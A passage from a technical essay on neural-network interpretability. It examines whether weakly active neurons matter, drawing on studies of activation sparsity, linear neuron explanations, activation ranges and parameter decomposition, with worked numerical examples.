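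Concentration alone doesn't show what any of these neurons represents. To show that, the researcher would have to predict what a particular neuron does on new prompts. If she claims that a neuron represents California, copying its activation from a prompt about San Diego should also favour Sacramento, and copying it from a prompt about Chicago should not. A random network may well contain a neuron with a large effect on the original pair of prompts, but there is no reason to expect that neuron to show this pattern.

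### A search procedure

A search for neurons with low activation and large effects can begin with a few hundred prompts, each with a matched partner, and a fixed output measure and set of token positions. Activation × gradient would miss the silent neuron in the table, and difference × gradient would miss a neuron that contributes the same amount on both prompts, so it is worth calculating both. RelP requires one more backward pass and may find neurons that both scores miss.

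The next step is to plot the size of each neuron's score against the size of its activation, on logarithmic axes. For activation × gradient, neurons with the same sensitivity lie along a diagonal, and the candidates are in the corner with low activations and high scores. Some will be there only because their output weight vectors, w_out, are long. A second plot, with each activation multiplied by the length of w_out, shows which candidates are still in the low range after correcting for this.

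We then ablate the candidates with at least two replacement values, such as zero and the activation on the matched prompt, because a neuron can have a large effect with one and not the other. We should also ablate some quiet neurons with low scores, to see how many influential neurons the scores miss. If none of 300 chosen at random has a large effect, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such neurons do, which could still be up to 1,000 in a population of 100,000.

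Each candidate also needs to be compared with random neurons from the same layer that have output weights of about the same length and similarly low activations. If ablating those neurons has a similar effect, the candidate isn't exceptional, and the layer may be very sensitive on these prompts. If the candidate's effect is much larger, its output weights must point in a direction that has an unusually strong effect on later layers or the unembedding.

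Finally, we repeat the ablations on prompts that we didn't use to select the neurons. Neurons rank highly partly by chance, so their effects will usually be smaller on the new prompts. An effect that falls from 1.0 to 0.7 is still worth explaining, but one that falls to 0.05 probably reflected something specific to the original prompts. The new set should include both close paraphrases of the original prompts and quite different ones, because a neuron may have a real effect in only a narrow context.

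## What a neuron's low activations do and mean

A search can find particular neurons that matter while nearly inactive, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical neuron's effect comes from its low activations. If that share is tiny, researchers lose little by describing neurons using only the inputs that activate them most strongly.

### How one neuron's effect is spread over its inputs

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured this share in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Its units are channels, each of which applies the same weights at every position in an image. The paper averaged each channel's activation over all positions to get one value per image.

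They zero-ablated every channel in turn and ran the network on 50,000 test photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each channel and photograph they calculated

impact = ½ × (correct with channel − correct without) / total correct + ½ × (loss without − loss with) / total loss

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the totals cover all the photographs. A positive impact means that the channel helps. They then ranked the photographs by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring their signs. The table gives the average share of a channel's total impact that falls on its most activating photographs. Layers 1 to 4 are the network's main groups of layers, in order.

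| Most activating photographs | First convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% (1,000) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% (25,000) | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

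The half of the photographs with the lowest activations accounts for about 23% of the impact overall, 45% in the first convolution and 15% in layer 4. Two common labelling methods use only the photographs with the highest activations. MILAN uses the top 15, which account for 0.26% of the impact, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which account for 1.5%.

Those last figures are less damning than they seem, because strong activations matter more individually but are very rare. For 100 photographs out of 50,000 to account for half of the impact, each would need 250 times the average impact. They have 7.6 times the average, while a photograph in the lower half has a little under half the average.

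"Lower half" is also relative to each channel, so activations in it need not be near zero. A channel that detects edges probably responds to almost every photograph, so zeroing it removes a good deal of activation even on the photographs that activate it least. This may be why the lower half's share is so large in the first convolution. Photographs on which a channel had zero activation contribute nothing to the 23%, so the measure misses any case in which zero activation carries information.

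### Noise in the lower half

Adding up absolute changes counts noise as well as helpful effects. For example, a channel might help on its 5,000 most activating photographs, with an impact of 10 units on each. On each of the other 45,000 it might have an impact of 2 units, helping in half of the cases and harming in the other half. The absolute impacts add up to 50,000 units for the top 10% and 90,000 for the rest, so the top 10% accounts for 36% of the total. If we keep the signs, the 90,000 units cancel and the top 10% accounts for all of the channel's net benefit. The real average share for the top 10% is 31%, so noise of this kind could explain much of the result.

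Keeping the signs also has a drawback, because a channel may have real effects that help on some photographs and hurt on others. A better check would compare each channel's impact on the lower half with the impact of small random changes to the same channel.

Some of the impact at low activations probably also comes from photographs on which two categories were nearly tied, and has little to do with what the channel detects. A small change in the network's output can change the answer on such a photograph. If the network gets 40,000 photographs right with a total loss of 50,000, that one changed answer counts as much as a change of 1.25 in the loss.

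### Zeroing the smallest activations in language models

Engineers have tested how much small activations matter because they want models to run faster. When an activation is exactly 0, the computer doesn't need to read the weights that multiply it. Newer language models rarely produce exact zeros, but engineers can set the smallest activations to 0, a technique called activation sparsity, and measure how much worse the model becomes.

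*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple method called TEAL. It chooses thresholds in advance from activations on general text, then zeroes every value whose magnitude is below the threshold as the model runs. TEAL does this to the inputs of every weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks. Only the inputs to the down-projection are activations of MLP neurons. The others are mostly coordinates of the normalised residual stream.

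The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for four models, and Llama-3-8B's average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Share zeroed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B, test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.87 | 2.93 | 5.07 | 4.92 | 68.1 |
| 25% | 5.94 | 3.02 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 67.7 |
| 40% | 6.21 | 3.52 | 5.22 | 5.13 | 66.2 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 5.31 | 63.4 |
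| 65% | 9.06 | 6.29 | 6.62 | 6.23 | 52.6 |

Zeroing the smallest quarter of activations barely reduces performance, and zeroing half makes text generation up to 1.8 times as fast with a modest loss in performance. The size of that loss depends on the measure. At 50%, perplexity rose more in Llama-3-70B (47%) than in Llama-3-8B (14%), but the larger model lost about 2 points on the six tests while the smaller one lost nearly 5.

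MLP neurons tolerate this zeroing best. Liu and colleagues used a search to choose how many inputs to zero at each matrix, and it consistently zeroed more of the down-projection's inputs, which are the neurons' activations, than of the other MLP inputs. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, it zeroed about 60% of them when the target for the whole model was 50%. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a different rule, which keeps the largest activations until they make up a chosen share of the layer's total activation magnitude. Within the MLP, the highest sparsity at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy was greatest for the neurons' activations. This limit tended to rise with model size and varied considerably from task to task.

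A test of an earlier method, CATS, shows roughly how many neurons can be zeroed before performance drops sharply. CATS zeroes only neurons with small gates. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing 56% of the neurons raised perplexity from 5.07 to 5.52, and zeroing 90% raised it to 43.8. These results overstate the damage from removing low activations, because a neuron with a small gate can still have a large activation. But *SGA-Sparse* (2026) found a similar limit across methods. At 75% or 85% sparsity in the MLP, every method that did not retrain the model lowered average accuracy by more than 10 points in three Llama models.

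Liu and colleagues found that zeroing small activations did much more damage at the first few tokens of a text than later, and they connect this with the unusual amount of attention that those tokens receive. In their perplexity tests, they didn't zero any activations in the first half of the context, so the small effects in the table don't apply to small activations at the first token.

### Correcting for output weights

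Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small activation could have a large effect if its weights are large, but decided that ranking by size worked well enough in practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WINA*, tested the obvious correction. They rank activations by

score = |activation| × length of the weight vector that it multiplies

The size of an MLP neuron's contribution to the residual stream is the size of its activation times the length of its output weight vector. A neuron with an activation of 0.05 and output weights of length 8 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while one with an activation of 0.2 and output weights of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.1. TEAL ranks neurons by activation size alone, so it would zero the first neuron before the second. WINA also accounts for the length of the weights and would do the reverse.

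WINA also transforms the weights beforehand so that the weight vectors within a matrix are at right angles. To separate the two changes, Chen and colleagues applied TEAL to the transformed models as well. These are the average scores of Llama-3-8B on eight tests of common-sense reasoning, where the unmodified model scores 72.99:

| Share zeroed | TEAL | TEAL, transformed weights | WINA |
|---|---|---|---|
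| 25% | 72.82 | 72.91 | 73.09 |
| 40% | 71.60 | 72.05 | 72.43 |
| 50% | 70.03 | 70.36 | 71.05 |
| 65% | 62.02 | 63.52 | 65.63 |

At 65% sparsity, WINA beats TEAL by 3.61 points, of which 1.50 come from the transformation and 2.11 from considering the weights. At 25% and 40%, considering the weights made little difference here and slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's score. This suggests that few of the very smallest activations have weights large enough to make them important, and that more of the moderately small ones do.

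Scores fall more on harder tasks. In Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, WINA at 65% sparsity lowered scores by about 3 points on common-sense reasoning but by 13 on school mathematics problems. A small average drop on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that small activations are unimportant for long calculations.

A neuron's sensitivity depends on the direction of its output weights as well as their length. How much an activation matters also depends on which weights multiply it. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) reports that three attention matrices in Llama-3-8B take the same vector as input, yet TEAL's search gave each a different rate of zeroing. *WiSparse* (2026) reports that the damage from zeroing activations also varies from one part of a model to another, and doesn't simply rise or fall from the early layers to the late ones.

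Replacing an activation with its typical value can work better than replacing it with zero. *RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical values of SiLU gates are often some distance from zero. Its method subtracts each gate's median, discards the remainder if it is small, and adds back the median's contribution at the end of the MLP block. A gate with a median of −0.15 can then be dropped when it is −0.14, because only the difference of 0.01 is lost. Averaged over five models, the method improved on TEAL by 1.60 points at 50% sparsity and 3.29 at 60%. It also rotates the other activations, so we can't attribute these gains to the shift alone. Like mean and peak ablation, the method assumes that an activation is dispensable when it is close to its usual value.

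### Why both results can hold

ResNet-50's low activations seem to account for a fair share of the total effect, and language models can do without half of their activations. These results are compatible, partly because Oikarinen and Weng compared one unit's activations on many inputs, whereas activation sparsity methods compare many units' activations on one input. An activation can be in the lower half of a neuron's range and still be among the largest in its layer, in which case TEAL would keep it.

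The two kinds of study also add up effects differently. Liu and colleagues observed that the activations of MLP neurons roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. In this distribution, the smaller half of the activations makes up 15% of their total size but only 3% of their total squared size. If the neurons' output vectors have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, their contributions partly cancel, and removing the smaller half would produce a squared error of only 3% in the layer's output. Oikarinen and Weng instead added absolute changes, which does not allow for this cancellation.

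Song and colleagues measured something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing half of the inputs to the attention and gate matrices, without any rotation. The zeroed half held 4.4% of the total squared contribution, and the squared error in the output was 2.1%.

Small contributions add up when they point the same way. A hundred vectors of length 0.01 have a sum of length 1 if they are parallel, but only 0.1 if they are at right angles to each other. The nearly closed gates that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied are an example of small contributions that add up.

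Finally, a small average increase in loss can include a few large effects. Zeroing half of Llama-3-8B's activations raised its loss by about 0.13 per token. That could mean 0.13 on every token, or 2.6 on one token in twenty and nothing on the rest. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so TEAL zeroes more than 200,000 of them at each token. One of these could shift a particular answer by a whole logit without noticeably changing the average. Zeroing them all together can also hide effects that cancel. These experiments therefore support the claim that most low activations are negligible, but they can't rule out that a particular one matters.

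### Different inputs at different activation levels

If some low activations matter, we need to know whether a neuron's usual description applies to them. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range of each channel's activation into eight equal intervals and recorded which categories of photograph fell into each. Channel 140 in layer 4 responds to birds at almost every level, though the kind of bird varies. Channel 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations but mostly to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a description based on the photographs that activate it most leaves out the animals.

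They interpret this as two distinct roles. The roles may be less separate than they look, since ImageNet has a category for dog sleds, and a channel that partly detects sled dogs in snow could respond weakly to dogs elsewhere. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so we would expect about 12% of the photographs in any activation range to show dogs even if the channel did not respond to them. Only a share well above that is evidence of a response to dogs.

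The chart also doesn't show what the channel's low activations do. The network averages each channel at the end of layer 4 over positions, multiplies the average by a fixed weight for each category, and adds the result to that category's final score. The weight is the same for small and large activations. If channel 136 has a weight of 0.5 for "ski", an average activation of 0.3 on a photograph of a husky adds 0.15 to the score for "ski". The channel would help with dogs only if its weights for dog categories were also high. A neuron can respond to different things at different activation levels, but its direct effect on the scores has the same direction at every positive activation and reverses only if the activation is negative.

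### Linear explanations

To describe the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng write a channel's activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + ...

Here P is the probability that the concept is in the image. If the weights were, for example, 2.6 for skis and 0.5 for dogs, the predicted activation would be 2.6 for a photograph that certainly shows skis and no dog, and 0.5 for one that certainly shows a dog and no skis. With weights, we can describe a channel that responds strongly to one concept and weakly to another, which we can't do with a single label.

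The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text describes an image. A regression first finds promising concepts among thousands of candidates. A search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would hardly improve the prediction. The explanations for layer 4 of ResNet-50 average between four and five concepts.

They scored explanations by simulation, which means using an explanation to predict a channel's activation on images that played no part in producing it. A different SigLIP model made the predictions. One score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The other, ablation scoring, replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and measures the average change in loss, ignoring its sign:

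ablation score = 1 − (change in loss with predicted activations) / (change in loss with the mean activation)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The table gives the results for layer 4. Network Dissection is an older method that matches channels with labelled regions of images.

| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
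| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation from labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Linear explanations clearly do better, but the comparison favours them because they can use several concepts, while the other methods were designed to describe only the strongest activations. Using related SigLIP models as both explainer and simulator also helps a little. With a simulator from another family, the best correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

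The scores are low in absolute terms. At a correlation of 0.38, the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in a channel's activation. An ablation score of 0.073 means that if mean ablation changed the loss by 0.0100, using the predicted activations instead would still change it by about 0.0093. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of this is because many neurons have no simple explanation, although poor explanations or a poor simulator could also contribute.

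An explanation could correlate highly with a neuron's activations without explaining the low ones. For example, a channel might have an activation of 5 on 2% of images and values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 on the rest. An explanation that identified the 2% perfectly and predicted the same value for all other images would have a correlation of 0.98, but it would explain none of the variation in the lower range. A score calculated only within that range would test a claim about low activations.

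An alternative is to explain each activation level separately. Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's activation range into five parts and explained each part with its own logical combination of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng object that the resulting explanations, with up to 15 concepts per neuron, are hard to understand.

### Activation ranges as units of meaning

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, go further and claim that the basic unit of interpretation is a range of activations within a neuron. Their method, NeuronLens, gives each neuron a separate range for each concept:

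range = mean activation on that concept ± 2.5 standard deviations

To remove a concept from the model, the method zeroes a neuron only when its activation falls within that concept's range. If a neuron averages 2.0 on sports news with a standard deviation of 0.4, the range runs from 1.0 to 3.0. If it averages 0.5 on business news with the same standard deviation, only about 11% of its activations on business news fall into the range, and the rest stay as they are.

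The researchers tested this on text classification by zeroing 50% of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the models' average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the class they wanted to remove and on the other classes. AG-News is a collection of news stories, and DBPedia-14 is a collection of encyclopedia entries.

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range |
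|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| BERT, AG-News | 27.1 | 26.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Zeroing only within the range removed the target class almost as well and usually did less harm to the others, although the harm in Llama was still enormous. The paper states that this held in all settings, but one of the four AG-News classes in GPT-2 was an exception. There, the range method lowered accuracy on the other classes by 8.0 points instead of 2.4, and the average probability of the right answer by 51 points instead of 4.

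We would expect the range method to do less harm to other classes even if the ranges had no special meaning. It zeroes nearly all the same values on the target class but fewer on the others, so it intervenes less on the inputs where harm is measured. The results show that the distributions of activations differ between classes, which is useful for editing a model, but not that later layers treat a value of 2.0 as one concept and 0.5 as another.

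There are further reasons not to apply this to quiet MLP neurons. The "neurons" in NeuronLens are coordinates of the hidden state near the end of the model, where no nonlinearity favours single coordinates. Haider and colleagues found that activations there roughly follow a bell curve for each class. MLP neurons instead have a Laplace-like distribution of activations concentrated around zero, so ranges for different concepts would probably overlap heavily at low values. And if a concept's range is centred on zero, setting the neuron to zero hardly changes its activation. Testing whether such a range carries meaning would require a different replacement value, such as the neuron's activation on another concept.

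### What a label predicts about a weak activation

A label based on a neuron's strongest inputs can provide some evidence about an input where the neuron is weak, because the labelled feature is probably absent there. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of the inputs with the feature strongly activate the neuron, which can't be determined from the strongest inputs alone. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 photographs show snow. If a channel is strongly active on 700 of these and on nothing else, then only 0.6% of the photographs on which it is weak show snow, compared with 2% of all photographs. If it is strongly active on only 100 of the snowy photographs, the figure is 1.8%, so a weak activation is almost no evidence that snow is absent. The channel's top 15 photographs could be identical in the two cases, and the label "snow" would look equally good.

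We can't use the label to predict what is in the photograph instead, or to estimate how much the output would change if we removed the small activation. The neuron's output weights are more useful here because they at least give the direction of its direct effect.

Suppose that zeroing channel 136, which is labelled "snow", changes the network's answer on a photograph of a husky to another breed. The label would not be enough to show that the network used snow to recognise the husky, because the channel might be responding to the dog, to a pale background, or to something we could not name.

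To decide between these, we could collect other photographs with similar activations and compare their contents with those of the whole collection. We could then edit the husky photograph, changing only the background or only the dog, and measure the activation and the effect of ablation each time. If both measurements depend on the background, the snow label may apply even at this low activation. If both depend on the dog, the channel needs another description at this level. If neither measurement depends on the background or the dog, the effect is real, but we have no evidence that the channel represents either one in this photograph.

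## Choosing between a single-neuron and a distributed explanation

Suppose we zero a neuron with an activation of 0.2 and the model's answer changes from "are" to "is". This ablation supports only one of the three claims we make if we say that the neuron is the reason the model wrote "are".

### Necessity, representation and explanation

A neuron is necessary for an output if ablating it changes that output. It represents a nameable feature if its activation follows some property of the input, such as a plural subject, across many inputs. It explains the output if we can use what it represents and what it does to show why the model gave this answer rather than another, and to predict what the model would do if the input changed.

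*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability with neuroscience and finds the same mistakes in both. Researchers have found linguistic properties in the activations of models whose task doesn't require those properties, so finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Ablation can show that a component matters, but the resulting drop in performance is often consistent with several accounts of what the component does.

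When two outputs are nearly tied, a neuron can be necessary for the result without explaining it. Suppose 500 neurons each add 0.04 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", or 20 in total, and the rest of the model subtracts 19.98. "Are" wins by 0.02. Zeroing any one of the 500 lowers the difference to −0.02, and the model writes "is". Each of the 500 is therefore necessary, but naming one doesn't explain the answer, because each of the other 499 contributed as much.

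If "are" won by 5 instead, none of the 500 would be necessary, although each would still add 0.04.

A component can also be necessary without representing what the input is about. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are necessary for the model to work at all, but they are nearly the same on every input, so they can't carry information about its content to later layers.

### The case for neurons as parts

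The best evidence for single neurons comes from Arora and colleagues. They tested sets of neurons on four kinds of sentence, including ones with a distracting noun, such as "The athlete that the managers like". They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of prompts for each kind and tested them on 40 others. They used two scores:

faithfulness = (m with only the set intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

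completeness = (m with only the set ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

Here m is the logit difference. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4 in the whole model and 0 with everything ablated, a set that gives an m of 3.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If ablating that set leaves m at 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

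The set described earlier, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, scored almost perfectly on both. Many researchers had given up on neurons as too polysemantic and turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. But in this test, sets of neurons did as well as similarly sized sets of those features. Neurons also avoid a drawback of sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the model's activations only approximately.

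Arora and colleagues then looked for steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores on this question and picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has just two neurons, made the model name the capital of another state.

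This would be hard to explain if those two neurons had nothing to do with Texas. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions and chose a separate factor for each group. A negative factor also reverses the sign of an activation, which may produce values the neuron never has on real text. The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can control particular steps, but not that these 23 are enough to produce the answer.

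Whether neurons are good units for an explanation is a separate dispute from whether one neuron is enough. These results suggest that neurons are often good units, but a single neuron clearly isn't enough to explain subject-verb agreement. A set of 200 neurons is a distributed explanation even if every neuron in it has a clear role, and Arora and colleagues concede that such sets are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

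### Selectivity and importance

Researchers studying image classifiers had earlier debated whether the neurons that are easiest to label also matter most. A class-selective neuron responds much more strongly to one category than to the others. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicts how much ablating it reduces accuracy. They also found that networks that do well on new images depend less on single neurons than networks that have memorised random labels.

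Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested this in small networks without convolutions, training 35 to 50 copies of each with different random starting weights. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, and measured selectivity as

selectivity = largest value over all classes c of Σ P(t | c) × log(P(t | c) / P(t))

where t is "active" or "inactive", and the sum covers both. If a neuron is active on every image of one class out of ten equally common classes and on no others, its selectivity is log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.3. If it is active equally often on every class, its selectivity is 0.

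In a later study, selectivity was a poor guide to importance across all the neurons in a network, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But within each layer of networks with ReLU, ablating the more selective neurons tended to do more damage. Both results can hold because typical selectivity differs greatly between layers, an example of Simpson's paradox. For instance, two neurons in an early layer might have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and ablating them might lower accuracy by 3 and 4 points, respectively. Two neurons in a later layer might have selectivities of 1.5 and 2.0, and ablating them might lower accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron in each layer matters more, but the two most selective neurons overall matter least.

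Another reply to Morcos and colleagues, which Amjad and colleagues summarise, is that average accuracy can hide a large effect on one category. With 100 equally common categories, ablating a neuron essential for recognising only one of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. In the image classifier AlexNet, ablating the ten neurons most informative about one category lowered detection of that category by more than 40% on average.

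Selective neurons can therefore be important, but a clear label is not evidence that a neuron matters on a particular input. These experiments also provide little evidence about weak activations, because a ReLU neuron counted as active whether its activation was 0.01 or 5.

### Functions spread across directions

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues for distributed explanations. According to the paper, a network can keep two functions separate even if no neuron specialises in either, because each function may have its own subspace, a set of directions across many neurons.

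Their test is the double dissociation, which neuroscientists use to show that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Ablating part A should damage the first ability but not the second, and ablating part B should do the reverse. They score it as

score = smaller of the two intended drops − larger of the two unintended drops

with negative results counted as 0. If the intended drops in accuracy are 0.5 and 0.4 and the unintended ones are 0.1 and 0.05, the score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

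Researchers trained recurrent networks with 256 units on eleven tasks and tried to separate two of them, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Ablating sets of single units gave a score of 0.59 in networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and 0 in networks with tanh. When the researchers instead looked for directions across the tanh units, the score rose to 0.37 with directions at right angles to each other and 0.47 without that restriction. Both softplus and tanh act on each unit separately, so this property alone doesn't ensure that single units specialise.

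A single direction can explain a model's output as poorly as a single neuron can. In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy motion and colour inputs, along with a context signal that indicated which to report. The researchers used regression to find the direction in each network's activity that best predicted the context. Activity along this direction predicted the context almost perfectly (R² above 0.999), yet removing the direction at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

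A direction can represent the context even if a later unit doesn't depend on that direction. For example, suppose one unit's activation is c + n and another's is n, where c is the context (1 or −1) and n is some other signal. The first minus the second is exactly c, so this direction predicts the context perfectly. Removing the direction changes both activations to n + c/2. A later unit that adds the two activations gets c + 2n both before and after the removal.

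Larger subspaces did better. When Saha and colleagues ablated a 15-dimensional subspace for motion, accuracy on motion fell by about 39%, to roughly chance, while accuracy on colour fell by less than 4%. Ablating the colour subspace reduced accuracy on colour much more than accuracy on motion.

A flexible enough search might find such a split in any network, so the paper includes several controls. Random transformations that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.261 for the learned ones. Transformations learned from shuffled labels scored 0.010. The method also did not separate pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, which is the correct result.

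The evidence from larger models is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, separate "under subspace ablation". But for these models, the researchers checked only whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence within a subspace shared the right property. This doesn't test whether the model's output depends on the subspace. They also used averaged representations from the second-to-last layer. In the language models, the coordinates of these representations are apparently those of the residual stream, so the failure to separate syntax from semantics by coordinate is not good evidence that MLP neurons don't separate them.

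### Grouping neurons by what they contribute

Neurons can also be grouped by how they affect the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top logit on 50,000 photographs. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations. The autoencoder produced "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

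At every layer, fewer channels accounted for most of the contributions than for most of the activations. We would expect this if many active channels make little difference to the answer. The contributions also show when a channel makes the answer less likely. Its activation can't show this because ReLU activations are never negative.

To test the modes, Melander and colleagues found the ones most closely associated with each category and ablated their most heavily weighted channels. For black widow spiders, ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced recognition of the spider and left other categories largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 categories, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations. They also did so in a vision transformer, although ablation worked less well there. Melander and colleagues have not yet run this test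 on language models.

Grouping channels by contribution suits low-activation neurons better than grouping them by activation, because a channel with low activation and a steep slope can still contribute a lot. But the published modes use only positive contributions, so they would omit a channel that mainly suppresses an answer, however large its effect. The ablations also remove whole groups, so they don't show which channels in a group are necessary.

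### Importance as the inability to ablate

Parameter decomposition drops the assumption that neurons are the parts. It splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simpler matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

A decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of terms called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and adds a multiple of another direction, u, to the output. An MLP layer's output weight matrix is already such a sum, with one term per neuron. Each neuron's term depends only on that neuron's activation and adds a multiple of its w_out. A decomposition could therefore produce single neurons, directions across many neurons, or a mixture.

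Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define a subcomponent's causal importance by whether it can be ablated. The importance g is a number between 0 and 1 that can change with each input. During training, they multiply every subcomponent by

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The model's output has to stay the same whatever the masks are, and training pushes every g as low as this allows.

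This definition of importance doesn't include activation. A subcomponent with an activation of 0.01 can have an importance of 1, and a strongly active one can have an importance of 0 if later layers suppress its effect. But the 2025 method predicts each subcomponent's importance from its own activation alone. If that activation is 0.2 on two inputs, the method predicts the same importance for both, even if the output is sensitive to the activation on only one.

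That paper covered only toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The new version predicts each subcomponent's importance from the model's activations in all layers, which could in principle tell those two inputs apart. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which only 205 on average were important at a given token. When the researchers ablated the rest by random amounts, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. When they completely removed every subcomponent with an importance of 0, it rose to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore keeps much of the model's behaviour but loses a noticeable part.

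### Parts that can be removed together but not singly

Two subcomponents may cancel. Suppose A adds 2 to a logit difference and B subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the difference by 2. A method that only tested removing all the discarded parts together might discard both. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same whichever combination of the discarded parts is ablated, so they count both as important.

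The output must stay the same whichever unimportant components are removed, because testing only the removal of all of them together would allow a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate component for each input that only reproduces the model's output on that input, and declare the rest unimportant. Removing the rest together would leave the output unchanged, even though the components had no relation to how the model works. Removing only some of them would usually change the output, because the remaining components, invented for other inputs, would disrupt it.

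Under the strict rule, a weakly active neuron that cancels the effect of another component can count as important, because ablating it alone can have a large effect, even though the two together contribute nothing to the answer. The neuron is necessary, but explaining the answer would require describing the pair, and perhaps why the model computes two things that cancel.

The reverse problem arises when either of two parts is enough. The rule then doesn't allow both to have an importance of 0, but it doesn't determine which one must stay, so the method's choice could be arbitrary.

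The same problem can involve many parts at once. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. A divergence of 40 means the output changed drastically, so some sets of these subcomponents are very important together.

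They want a decomposition that is more robust, but not necessarily completely robust. A search of this kind can exploit tiny amounts of interference from many parts that play almost no role in normal runs, and counting all of them as important would make the explanation much longer for little gain. "Unimportant" then means that a part can be left out in the combinations we are likely to test, not necessarily in all of them.

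### What each account can say about a weak neuron

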